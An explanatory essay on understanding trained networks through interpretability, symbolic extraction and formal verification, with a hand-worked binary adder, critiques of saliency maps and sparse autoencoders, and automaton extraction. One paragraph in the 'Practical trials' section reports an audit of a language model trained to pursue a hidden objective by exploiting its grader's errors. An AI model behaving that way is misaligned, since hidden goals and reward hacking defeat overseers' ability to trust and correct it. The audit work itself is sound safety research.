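# Understanding what learned AI systems compute: symbolic extraction, formal verification and theory

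## What it means to understand a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Its developers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the constants. Unlike in ordinary software, nobody wrote down the steps that a trained network follows, and according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers almost never know the mechanisms behind what their systems can do.

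Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a trained network computes. Most of its methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a network after training without changing how it was trained. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of post-hoc work that describes a network's internal parts and how they cause its outputs. Other researchers convert the network into an automaton, a program or a formula that behaves the same way (symbolic extraction). Some prove mathematically that the network meets a specification, which is a precise statement of a property, for every input in a stated set (formal verification). Others try to work out from theory what training will produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to researchers who extracted automata from networks in the early 1990s, and describes their work as similar to present work on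 language models.

### Networks and how training sets them

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of constants (the weights), adds more constants (the biases) and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication followed by an addition. Two common choices of function are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1.

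A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a sequence of such layers with an input of fixed size. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some of its activations, the hidden state, forward to the next step. Any information used later has to fit in that hidden state. A transformer, the design behind language models, avoids this limit because each position in the text gathers information directly from other positions by a weighted average (attention). A small MLP then processes the result.

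Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what training consists of: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. Training starts from random weights, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a small step downhill:

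new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

It repeats this thousands or millions of times. A researcher can record every weight and activation along the way, but Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to understanding.

A network that adds binary numbers is small enough to print in full. Adding in binary works as on paper, from the lowest digit up. At each position, add the two bits and the carry, write 1 if the total is odd, and carry 1 if the total is 2 or more. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained a recurrent network with only two hidden units on all 256 sums of two numbers from 0 to 15. The loss was an unusual one, with no penalty while the network's confidence in the right bit lay between 90 and 98 per cent and a push back down above that. In one run the loss began at 0.69, about what coin-flipping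 would score, hovered at a low level for thousands of passes through the data, and fell to zero at pass 8,717. Anselmi then tidied some trained weights by hand into rounder numbers. One of the resulting networks has sixteen weights and biases, and it comes down to this:

h₁ = tanh(0.25·S + Z − 0.7)

h₂ = tanh(−2.25·S − 8.75·Z + 3.5)

Here S is the number of ones in the two input bits, and Z is −0.4·h₁ − 0.25·h₂, using the values of h₁ and h₂ from the previous step. The network outputs 1 when the readout, 4·h₁ + h₂ + 1, is positive. Starting from a hidden state of zero, the network computes 9 + 5 as follows.

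| Step | Bits in | h₁, h₂ | Readout | Output bit | Z afterwards | True carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.20, −0.76 | −0.55 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | −0.41, 0.82 | 0.19 | 1 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | −0.46, 0.92 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | −0.46, 0.93 | 0.09 | 1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | −0.63, 1.00 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The output, read from the bottom up, is 01110, or 14. This is correct, but even with every number visible, it is not obvious from the weights that this is an adder.

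### The current tools

Attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to one output. For an image classifier, the result is a heat map over the pixels, and for a language model, it is a score for each word. The simplest method is to change one part of the input at a time and record how the output changes. Other methods use the slope of the output with respect to each input. For example, the adder produces a 1 at step 2, and flipping any one of the four bits it has received so far turns that 1 into a 0. All four bits therefore get the same score, and the later bits get none.

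A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input. Researchers have often used probes to study what language networks represent, for instance whether a layer's activations reveal syntactic categories or sentence length. A probe yields an accuracy figure and, if it is linear, a weighted combination of activations that tracks the property. In the adder, Z is such a combination for the carry. Anselmi finds that Z stays between −0.058 and 0.015 when the carry is 0 and between 0.21 and 0.283 when the carry is 1, so any threshold between 0.015 and 0.21 separates the two cases.

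Sparse autoencoders are used to interpret networks in which a single unit responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a layer's activations into a usually much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It then rebuilds the activations from that list. People or another model label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which produces a dictionary of labelled features. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from networks with billions of weights. A sparse autoencoder is hardly necessary for the two-unit adder, though a dictionary with an entry for each combination of carry and output bit would be a natural result.

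Circuit discovery represents the network as a graph of parts and connections. Researchers disable or overwrite pieces of the graph and keep those that matter to the behaviour they are studying. The pieces they keep form a circuit, which they take to produce the behaviour. Overwriting also works on the adder. Just before step 2, Z is 0.27. Setting it to 0 and changing nothing else lowers the readout from 0.19 to −0.42, which flips the output from 1 to 0, as losing a carry should.

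### Four questions about one adder

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines understanding broadly, as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some practical goal such as controlling it. People who want to understand a network may want to know what procedure it carries out, whether it always has a given property, how often it will do a given thing, or why training produced this structure. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

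A circuit description explains a network's procedure by identifying what each part does. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with 20 recurrent units on binary addition, using noise to push the units towards +1 or −1 and a penalty to drive unneeded weights towards zero. Only three units stayed active. One held the carry, another held the carry from the previous step, and the third behaved like an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In base 10, ten units stayed active, and only the carry unit had a clear interpretation.

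An extracted program also describes the procedure, but it leaves out the parts of the network that implement it. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted code from another recurrent adder in which two lines do the computation. One sets the output to the XOR of both bits and the carry, and the other sets the new carry to 1 if those three add up to more than 1. Any programmer can read and run this code, but it doesn't show where in the network the carry is stored.

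Only a proof can show that the network adds correctly every time, because there are infinitely many possible sums. The specification is that the network follows the paper-and-pencil rule at every step of every sum. Anselmi's proof starts from the two intervals for Z. Two possible carries and three possible values of S give six cases, and Anselmi bounds the next Z and the readout in each. With carry 0 and two incoming ones, for example, the next Z lies between 0.2150 and 0.2760, inside the carry-1 interval, and the readout is at most −0.4659, so the output is 0. Checking only the ends of each interval would not be enough, because the two tanh terms pull in opposite directions and the extreme value can lie between the ends. In all six cases the output is correct and the next Z falls in the interval for the correct carry, so the same bounds apply at the next step and the proof covers sums of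 any length. The bounds also leave some slack, so the proof still holds if the weights change slightly. However, the proof applies to the tidied network. For the networks as training left them, Anselmi reports extensive tests with no errors.

A mechanistic estimate is a prediction about a network's behavior derived from its weights rather than its observed outputs. For example, suppose a network adds 64-bit numbers correctly except that it drops any carry that has to travel through twenty positions in a row. With random bits, a carry starts at a given position when both bits are 1 (probability 1/4), and each later position passes it along when exactly one of its bits is 1 (probability 1/2). The fault therefore spoils about one random sum in 95,000. This calculation requires knowing the mechanism but not running the network. Sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging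 the results, would probably miss the fault in ten thousand tries.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) offers a theory of why training produces such a structure in recurrent networks. Suppose two input sequences leave the network in nearby hidden states, and the correct outputs are the same whatever inputs follow. Moving one state towards the other then tends to reduce the loss, because nearby states give similar outputs, and training can merge them. Pairs whose correct outputs differ for some later inputs stay separate. According to the theory, merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights. Once enough states have merged, a finite set remains and the network can handle sequences of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe tested this on parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd) and on randomly generated automata. In the parity experiment,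 103,460 pairs of states merged, and every pair agreed on all future outputs.

They did not test addition, but the prediction extends to it. Histories that differ in the carry or the current output bit must have separate hidden states, while all others may merge, so there can be as few as four groups of hidden states. Anselmi's adder has four such regions, and Michaud and colleagues found four clusters in theirs. These matches are weak support, since any correct adder that reads its output from the hidden state alone needs at least four groups. The predicted threshold in data and initial weights is a stricter test, and in the parity experiments accuracy on long sequences jumped from chance to perfect across such a boundary.

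### Tests for comparing methods

Methods that answer different questions are awkward to rank. Four tests nevertheless apply to all of them.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually does. Researchers who study circuits usually measure it by running the circuit alone and comparing its output with the whole network's, as defined in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a much stricter standard, requiring the explanation to track the computation the model really uses. A pocket calculator matches the adder's outputs perfectly but doesn't explain how the adder produces them. Overwriting Z and seeing the right bit flip does give evidence about how the adder computes. Faithfulness also tends to fall as circuits get smaller and easier to read. Several explanations may pass the same test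 equally well, which is the problem of identifiability, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues that the field's current criteria cannot guarantee a single explanation. Even untrained networks can yield convincing explanations. *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, recommends that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy.

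Coverage of unseen inputs matters because of distribution shift, a change between the inputs used in training or testing and those the network meets later. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2020) trained networks on strings of at most 100 symbols and tested them on strings of a million. The networks trained with noise made no errors. On one task, a standard recurrent design, the LSTM, began to fail only at around 300,000 symbols, so both would have passed a test that stopped at 100,000. Anselmi's tests included every sum of two numbers up to 14 bits, some 268 million pairs. Nobody can do the same for 64 bits, so showing that a network is correct at that size requires an argument that covers all inputs.

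The adder is least impressive on the test of size. It has sixteen constants, while modern networks have millions to trillions. Anselmi's proof needed only six cases because the adder stores everything it carries forward in a single number, Z, and a larger network may have no such summary. Michaud and colleagues worked on 62 small tasks, using networks with hidden states of 1 to 81 numbers.

It also matters whether anyone knew the answer beforehand, because a known answer makes checking possible. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods on language models, it is intractable to compute whether a circuit includes every part that matters without a known answer, so the benchmark also includes a model whose causally relevant parts are known. But knowing the answer also helps the researcher find it. Anselmi located the carry by asking which bit would come out if the next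 two inputs were a 0 and a 1. Such a pair leaves the carry unchanged and makes the output its opposite, so the output reveals the carry, but a researcher has to know how addition works to think of this test.

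## Explanation methods tested on untrained networks

Interpretability researchers rarely know in advance what an explanation method should find, but they nearly do for a network with random starting weights, because it has learned nothing. The method should return little for this network, or at least something visibly different from what it returns after training. If the two results look alike, the method is picking up the input data or the network's architecture, and its output is poor evidence of what training produced. The test takes little compute and requires no theory of the trained network. Several popular post-hoc methods have done badly on it.

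### Heat maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on attribution methods for image classifiers. They took trained networks, including Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and replaced the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they recomputed the heat map for the same image and compared it with the original, mainly by rank correlation (how closely the two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance).

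In a second experiment they shuffled the training labels, so that they were unrelated to the images, and trained networks to memorise them with over 95 per cent accuracy. On new images these networks did no better than chance. If a heat map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot be showing what the correctly trained network learned about how images relate to their labels.

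The plain gradient, meaning the slope for each pixel, and GradCAM, which uses slopes at the last convolutional layer, both changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative slopes on the way back through each ReLU, did not change however much of the network was random. With gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the outline of a junco in a photograph remained visible after several blocks of the network had become random. But the signs in these maps had become meaningless, as the rank correlation between the signed maps from the original and randomized networks fell to zero almost at once.

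Both of these methods multiply a slope by a pixel value. On a handwritten digit with a background of zeros, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the slopes are, so the result has the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which involves no network, and its pictures closely resembled those from Guided Backpropagation. Users can drop methods that fail the test, but passing doesn't prove that a method is accurate, because its maps can change with the weights and still misdescribe them.

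### Sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on each trained model and on three random versions of it. The first had the weights from before the first training step. The second had every weight matrix redrawn at random with the mean and variance of the trained one. The third was redrawn in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word). As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every embedding, so a repeated token got a different input each time.

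Heap and colleagues scored 100 features per autoencoder. For each feature, a language model wrote a description in the usual way, then saw passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description alone whether the marks were in the right places. On the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. But the random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, so the problem gets worse with size.

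In the 6.9-billion-weight model before training, one feature responds to the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a feature can arise without training because each word enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. Suppose an activation vector x is the sum of a few directions from a long list, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but z does not, so an autoencoder can still find it. Real layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments a random MLP preserved or strengthened this kind of structure.

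Heap and colleagues grant that the autoencoder has made no mistake here, because a random network does pass word identity along. They object to the score, which is as high for a detector of one word as for a learned concept. They also tried measuring how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, and this measure does distinguish the two kinds of feature. In trained models the spread grows in later layers, while in random ones most features stay tied to one or a few tokens.

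In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They tested this on two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fit the features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others.

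The closest match came from a version whose feature directions could each turn up to about 37 degrees from their random start, so it could still learn a fair amount. When the directions were frozen, the share of variance that the autoencoder could rebuild fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. Training the autoencoder therefore helps, but the usual scores for descriptions and concept detection barely reflect the improvement.

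The same researchers also showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions that make them up. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent.

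### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it had not corrected for the number of tests it ran. A scan divides a brain into thousands of small volumes, and testing each one at a 5% false positive rate flags about fifty in every thousand by chance.

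*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this episode and argues that interpretability has the same problem and a more serious one, non-identifiability. Several explanations can fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not show which is right. Plain statistical errors are easier to fix, since correcting for multiple comparisons removes many of them, as it would have for the salmon. Another common error is to claim something that wasn't measured, such as concluding that a network uses a concept because a probe can read it from the activations. An explanation may also fit the data poorly.

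The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate in a statistical model. A researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, which forms it may take, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The questions can include interventions, such as what the network would output if someone forced an activation to a given value. If exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest L, the task is identifiable. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them.

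The framework also includes a test against random networks. Run the same method on B random versions of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions the smallest possible p is 0.048, just under the customary 0.05, so the test need not be expensive.

Comparing probes on trained and untrained networks weakened several findings. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, detected whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. Another experiment probed the 160-million-weight Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places named in the text. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Adding random layers lowered this to 38 per cent, and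 the trained model's final layers were clearly above that baseline. This is decent evidence that training added some information about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The test shows only whether training added to what the words already reveal. A network can fail it and still contain the information, because a word like "awful" reveals a review's sentiment even after passing through random layers.

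Some researchers would rather wait for better methods than adopt more statistics. The paper responds that many improvements so far, such as limits on probe complexity, were statistical remedies that people introduced one method at a time. This argument seems right for probes and autoencoders but is less helpful for circuits.

### Two circuits for one XOR

Here is a network, built by hand, that computes XOR with four hidden units:

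h₁ = ReLU(x − y)

h₂ = ReLU(y − x)

h₃ = ReLU(x + y)

h₄ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2·h₄, and anything above 0.5 counts as a 1.

| x, y | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Whole network | Only h₁ and h₂ | Only h₃ and h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

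Keeping only hidden units h₁ and h₂ leaves a circuit that gives the right answer on all four inputs. It checks for "x but not y" and for "y but not x", and accepts either. Keeping only h₃ and h₄ leaves a circuit that is also right on all four inputs, but it counts the ones and cancels the count when there are two. The two circuits share no hidden units and are the same size, so preferring the smaller one does not help choose between them. Of the sixteen possible subsets of hidden units, six give the right answer on all four inputs.

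Richer questions, such as what the network outputs when one unit is forced to a given value, do help here. If we feed in 0, 0 and force h₁ to 1, the whole network outputs 1. The counting circuit does not contain h₁, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing h₃ to 1 rules out the other circuit in the same way. After enough such interventions, only the full set of four units remains as an explanation, which is correct but does not simplify the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same for an even simpler network, in which two copies of one input feed an OR gate, and shows that no preference that treats the copies alike can pick one of them.

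Trained networks behave like this too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, searched every possible circuit in it, and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. The units in each circuit could be labelled as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways consistent with the activations, which gives about 45,000 candidate explanations for this one network.

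They also tried the opposite approach, which starts from an algorithm and looks for places in the network whose activations match its steps under intervention. They tested two algorithms for XOR, and both matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Interventions, the remedy that worked in the hand-built example, therefore did not rule out either algorithm here.

The number of circuit explanations grows quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but not to one. Nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a large network, but Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last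 few layers alone. Whether language models are as ambiguous is an open question, though it is hard to see why greater size would remove the ambiguity.

Whether it matters that different circuits can explain the same network depends on what the explanation is for. If the goal is prediction, any circuit that predicts the network well will do, just as physics can use two formulations of mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, goes further and wants explanations mainly for the estimates they yield of a network's average behaviour. A circuit that predicts well may not be enough to remove a behaviour. In the network above, a circuit containing h₁ and h₂ has a perfect score, yet deleting both changes none of the network's answers. Researchers have seen the same in language models, where other components compensate when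 seemingly important ones are removed. If the network is inherently redundant, a better search won't find a single small circuit, and a method can at most report the alternatives.

### What a local explanation rules out

Circuits describe a mechanism, but many explanations in commercial and legal use concern only a single decision, such as why a bank refused one applicant. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that the recipient of such an explanation often can't safely conclude anything about the model's other decisions.

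Their definition compares the predictions that two sets of functions can make on a finite random sample of other cases. The first set contains every function that the recipient considers possible and that gives the same prediction for this applicant. The second contains the functions in the first set that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative only if, with positive probability, some function in the first set produces a pattern of predictions on the sample that no function in the second set produces.

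Take gradients, and suppose the model is f(x) = x, with slope 1 everywhere. Compare it with

g(x) = x − 0.002 · sin(1000 · (x − 0.5))

The two functions agree at x = 0.5 and never differ by more than 0.002, but the slope of g at x = 0.5 is 1 − 2 = −1. So according to one explanation a higher x raises the applicant's score, and according to the other it lowers it, even though the models are practically the same. Limiting how steep the function may be does not help, since the slope of g always stays between −1 and 3. The limit has to be on how fast the slope may change, because then the slope at one point constrains the function nearby. Günther and colleagues prove both statements in general.

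The same pattern holds for other popular methods, such as SHAP, which credits each input feature with its average effect on the output when other features take typical values. The scores at a given point depend only on the function's overall average and on its values at points that share at least one coordinate with that point. A decision tree of unlimited depth can isolate each case in a sample in a small region that contains none of those points, so it can predict anything there without changing the SHAP scores. If the tree's depth has a known limit, it can isolate only a limited number of cases, and the scores start to carry information once the sample is large enough.

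A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant a similar case with the opposite outcome. It is informative if that case is provably the nearest one, because every closer case must then share the applicant's outcome. The search methods used in practice do not guarantee that they find the nearest case. Collecting any finite number of explanations from an uninformative method does not make it informative.

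The theorems apply to tabular data and to conclusions that hold with certainty. Within that scope, the limit comes from the task rather than the algorithms. Overcoming it requires knowledge about the model, which a developer can supply by proving a bound on how fast the model's output changes or by training a model that is simple from the start. The theorems don't settle whether explanations support probable conclusions, which are what most people want from them, and Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data.

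### The cost of searching

Even where a best circuit exists, finding it may be infeasible. A circuit is a choice of which connections to keep, so a network with n connections has 2ⁿ candidates. The XOR network with two layers of three units has 18 connections and about 262,000 candidates, which a computer can check one by one. A network with 100 connections has about 10³⁰ candidates, too many to check this way.

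Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that any method, even one cleverer than brute force, works quickly on every network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) studies the problem of finding the smallest set of input features that settles a decision whatever values the other features take. An algorithm can solve this problem quickly for a perceptron, which has a single layer, but for a multilayer perceptron (MLP) the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it also contains harder problems. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies similar analysis to the search for circuits and shows that many versions of it are intractable, in some cases even when an approximate answer would do.

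These are worst-case results, and a trained network may be much easier than the worst case. In practice, researchers use shortcuts such as scoring components one at a time. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), the resulting circuit can depend heavily on the performance measure and cut-off the researcher chose. Since both choices are somewhat arbitrary, a circuit reported for only one setting deserves little confidence. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

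### Practical trials

Sparse autoencoders could be useful in practice even if their theoretical basis is weak. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes on the autoencoder's features, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. Korznikov and colleagues report a growing number of similar negative results. Their artificial data suggest that this may be partly because a probe cannot use the rarer features if the dictionary it relies on lacks most of them. There have also been practical successes, such as the probes on sparse-autoencoder features that the company Goodfire reported in 2025 it had put into production with Rakuten, an online retailer, to detect personal information.

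A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only look for something that a person has already thought of. The stronger reason to use sparse autoencoders is to search for problems that nobody has named. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known errors in the system that graded its answers, and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so it is hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed. An audit like this could include a null baseline, in which the organisers give some teams a model with no planted objective and count how many report one anyway.

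## From a recurrent network to a finite automaton and to code

Symbolic extraction replaces a whole network with an automaton or code, whereas circuits and labelled features describe only parts of it. Anyone can run the automaton or code on the same input as the network and compare the outputs. Researchers first developed symbolic extraction for recurrent networks, whose hidden state changes with each input symbol much as an automaton's state does.

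### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and an alphabet of symbols it can read. Its transition function gives the next state for each state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol. Its language is the set of strings it accepts.

For example, a finite automaton with two states, Even and Odd, can recognize the strings of the letters a and b that contain an even number of a's. It starts in Even, its only accepting state. Each a moves it to the other state, and each b leaves it where it is.

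A Moore machine is an automaton with an output for each state. For binary addition, it needs four states, one for each combination of carry and output bit. If the outputs are attached to the transitions instead, the automaton is a transducer and needs only two states, one for each carry value.

### Dividing up the hidden states

An early extraction method, published by Omlin and Giles in 1996, divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. Every combination of intervals is a region, and every region that the network reaches becomes a state of the automaton. The program starts from the region that contains the initial hidden state, feeds in each symbol, records which region the network moves to, and repeats this from every new region. It follows only one hidden state per region, so the automaton can be wrong if two hidden states in the same region behave differently.

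This can happen even in Anselmi's two-unit adder. Splitting each unit's range (−1 to 1) into halves puts the hidden states after steps 2 and 5 of the sum 9 + 5 in the same region, although the network outputs 1 at step 2 and 0 at step 5. Splitting the range into quarters separates the two states but raises the number of regions from 4 to 16.

A network with n hidden values has qⁿ regions. Omlin and Giles worked with 8 hidden values. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) tried the method with q = 2 on networks with at least 50 hidden values, and the method did not finish in 1,000 seconds. By then it had often produced more than 60,000 states, which still covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

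### Learning by queries

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) builds an automaton to describe a system without looking inside it. The algorithm relies on a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

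L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row is labelled with a string that leads to a state, and each column with an ending to add to that string. Each entry records whether the string followed by the ending is in the language. L* treats two strings with identical rows as leading to the same state until it finds an ending for which their entries differ.

For strings with an even number of a's, the table starts with one column, for the empty ending. L* queries the empty string, a and b, and gets the answers yes, no and yes. So b leads back to the start state, while a leads to a new one. L* then queries aa and ab, the two continuations of a.

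| String | In the language? | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | Even |
| a | no | Odd |
| b | yes | Even |
| aa | yes | Even |
| ab | no | Odd |

Every transition now leads to a known state, so L* proposes the two-state automaton. The teacher confirms it after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

Now suppose the teacher is a faulty network that accepts every string beginning with 20 a's. The five membership queries get the same answers, so L* proposes the same automaton. This time the correct reply is a counterexample, such as a string of 21 a's, which L* can add as a new column. The empty string and b had identical rows, but they differ in the new column because the network accepts 21 a's and rejects b followed by 21 a's. If the teacher keeps finding counterexamples, L* ends with the 23 states needed to recognize this faulty language.

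If the teacher answers correctly, L* always finds the smallest automaton, in time polynomial in the automaton's size and the length of the counterexamples. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the algorithm. Any doubt about an extracted automaton is therefore about whether the teacher answered correctly.

### A network as the teacher

Weiss and colleagues used trained recurrent networks as teachers. The network answers a membership query by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Random testing is a poor substitute because, in the example above, only about one long random string in two million would expose the fault. According to *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), no algorithm can decide in general whether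 two recurrent language models are equivalent if they are idealised ReLU networks with unlimited precision.

Weiss and colleagues therefore approximate the answer. They divide the hidden states into regions, as Omlin and Giles did, but start with one region and split it only when they have to. Their program explores the regions and the proposed automaton in parallel. If it finds a string that the network and the automaton classify differently, it returns that string as a counterexample.

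The program may also find that two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. There must be an ending for which the automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other, so the program adds it to both strings and runs the network on them. If the automaton is wrong about either of the longer strings, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the network also classifies the longer strings differently, and the program splits the region. Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement between the network and the automaton, but finding none does not prove that they are equivalent.

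The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard small languages in under two seconds. From networks trained to imitate random ten-state automata, it usually extracted automata with 10 or 11 states, which agreed with the network on about 99.9 per cent of strings of length 1,000. Extraction was no harder from networks with hidden layers of 500 units than from smaller ones.

The more useful results came from networks that had learned the wrong rule. One network had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings by whether their parentheses were balanced. Each of the first counterexamples increased the nesting depth that the extracted automaton could handle by one, but the ninth was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random testing found only two counterexamples in 400 seconds, and the network had classified both correctly.

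Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The perfect test score was weak evidence about other strings because the invalid test strings were altered copies of valid addresses, made in the same way as those in the training set. The method never extracted a good automaton from this network. After about three minutes, L* proposed one with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues call such badly trained networks "annoyingly frequent", and the method can expose them even when it does not finish extracting an automaton.

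### From clusters to Python

An automaton with hundreds of transitions is hard to read, and a task such as keeping a running total needs a different state for every number, though a short formula can cover them all. Michaud and colleagues built MIPS, a program that trains a recurrent network on a task and converts the network into Python code. In these networks, one MLP computes the new hidden state from the previous hidden state and the input, and another computes the output from the hidden state.

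MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. Five numbers define a network's size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of each of the two MLPs. MIPS orders the roughly 75 million combinations by complexity and trains five networks at each size it tries. It tries more complex sizes until one network makes no errors on a test batch of 65,536 samples, then narrows the range to find the smallest size that works.

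MIPS then simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights give exactly the same behaviour, because multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix does not change the output if the other weights compensate. Training ends at an arbitrary one of these sets, usually a messy one. MIPS picks a set in which the hidden numbers interact as little as possible, removes unnecessary constants, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds up the last five inputs, the extracted program stores those inputs in five variables and returns their sum. When this step was skipped, the program was full of constants such as 198 and 483.

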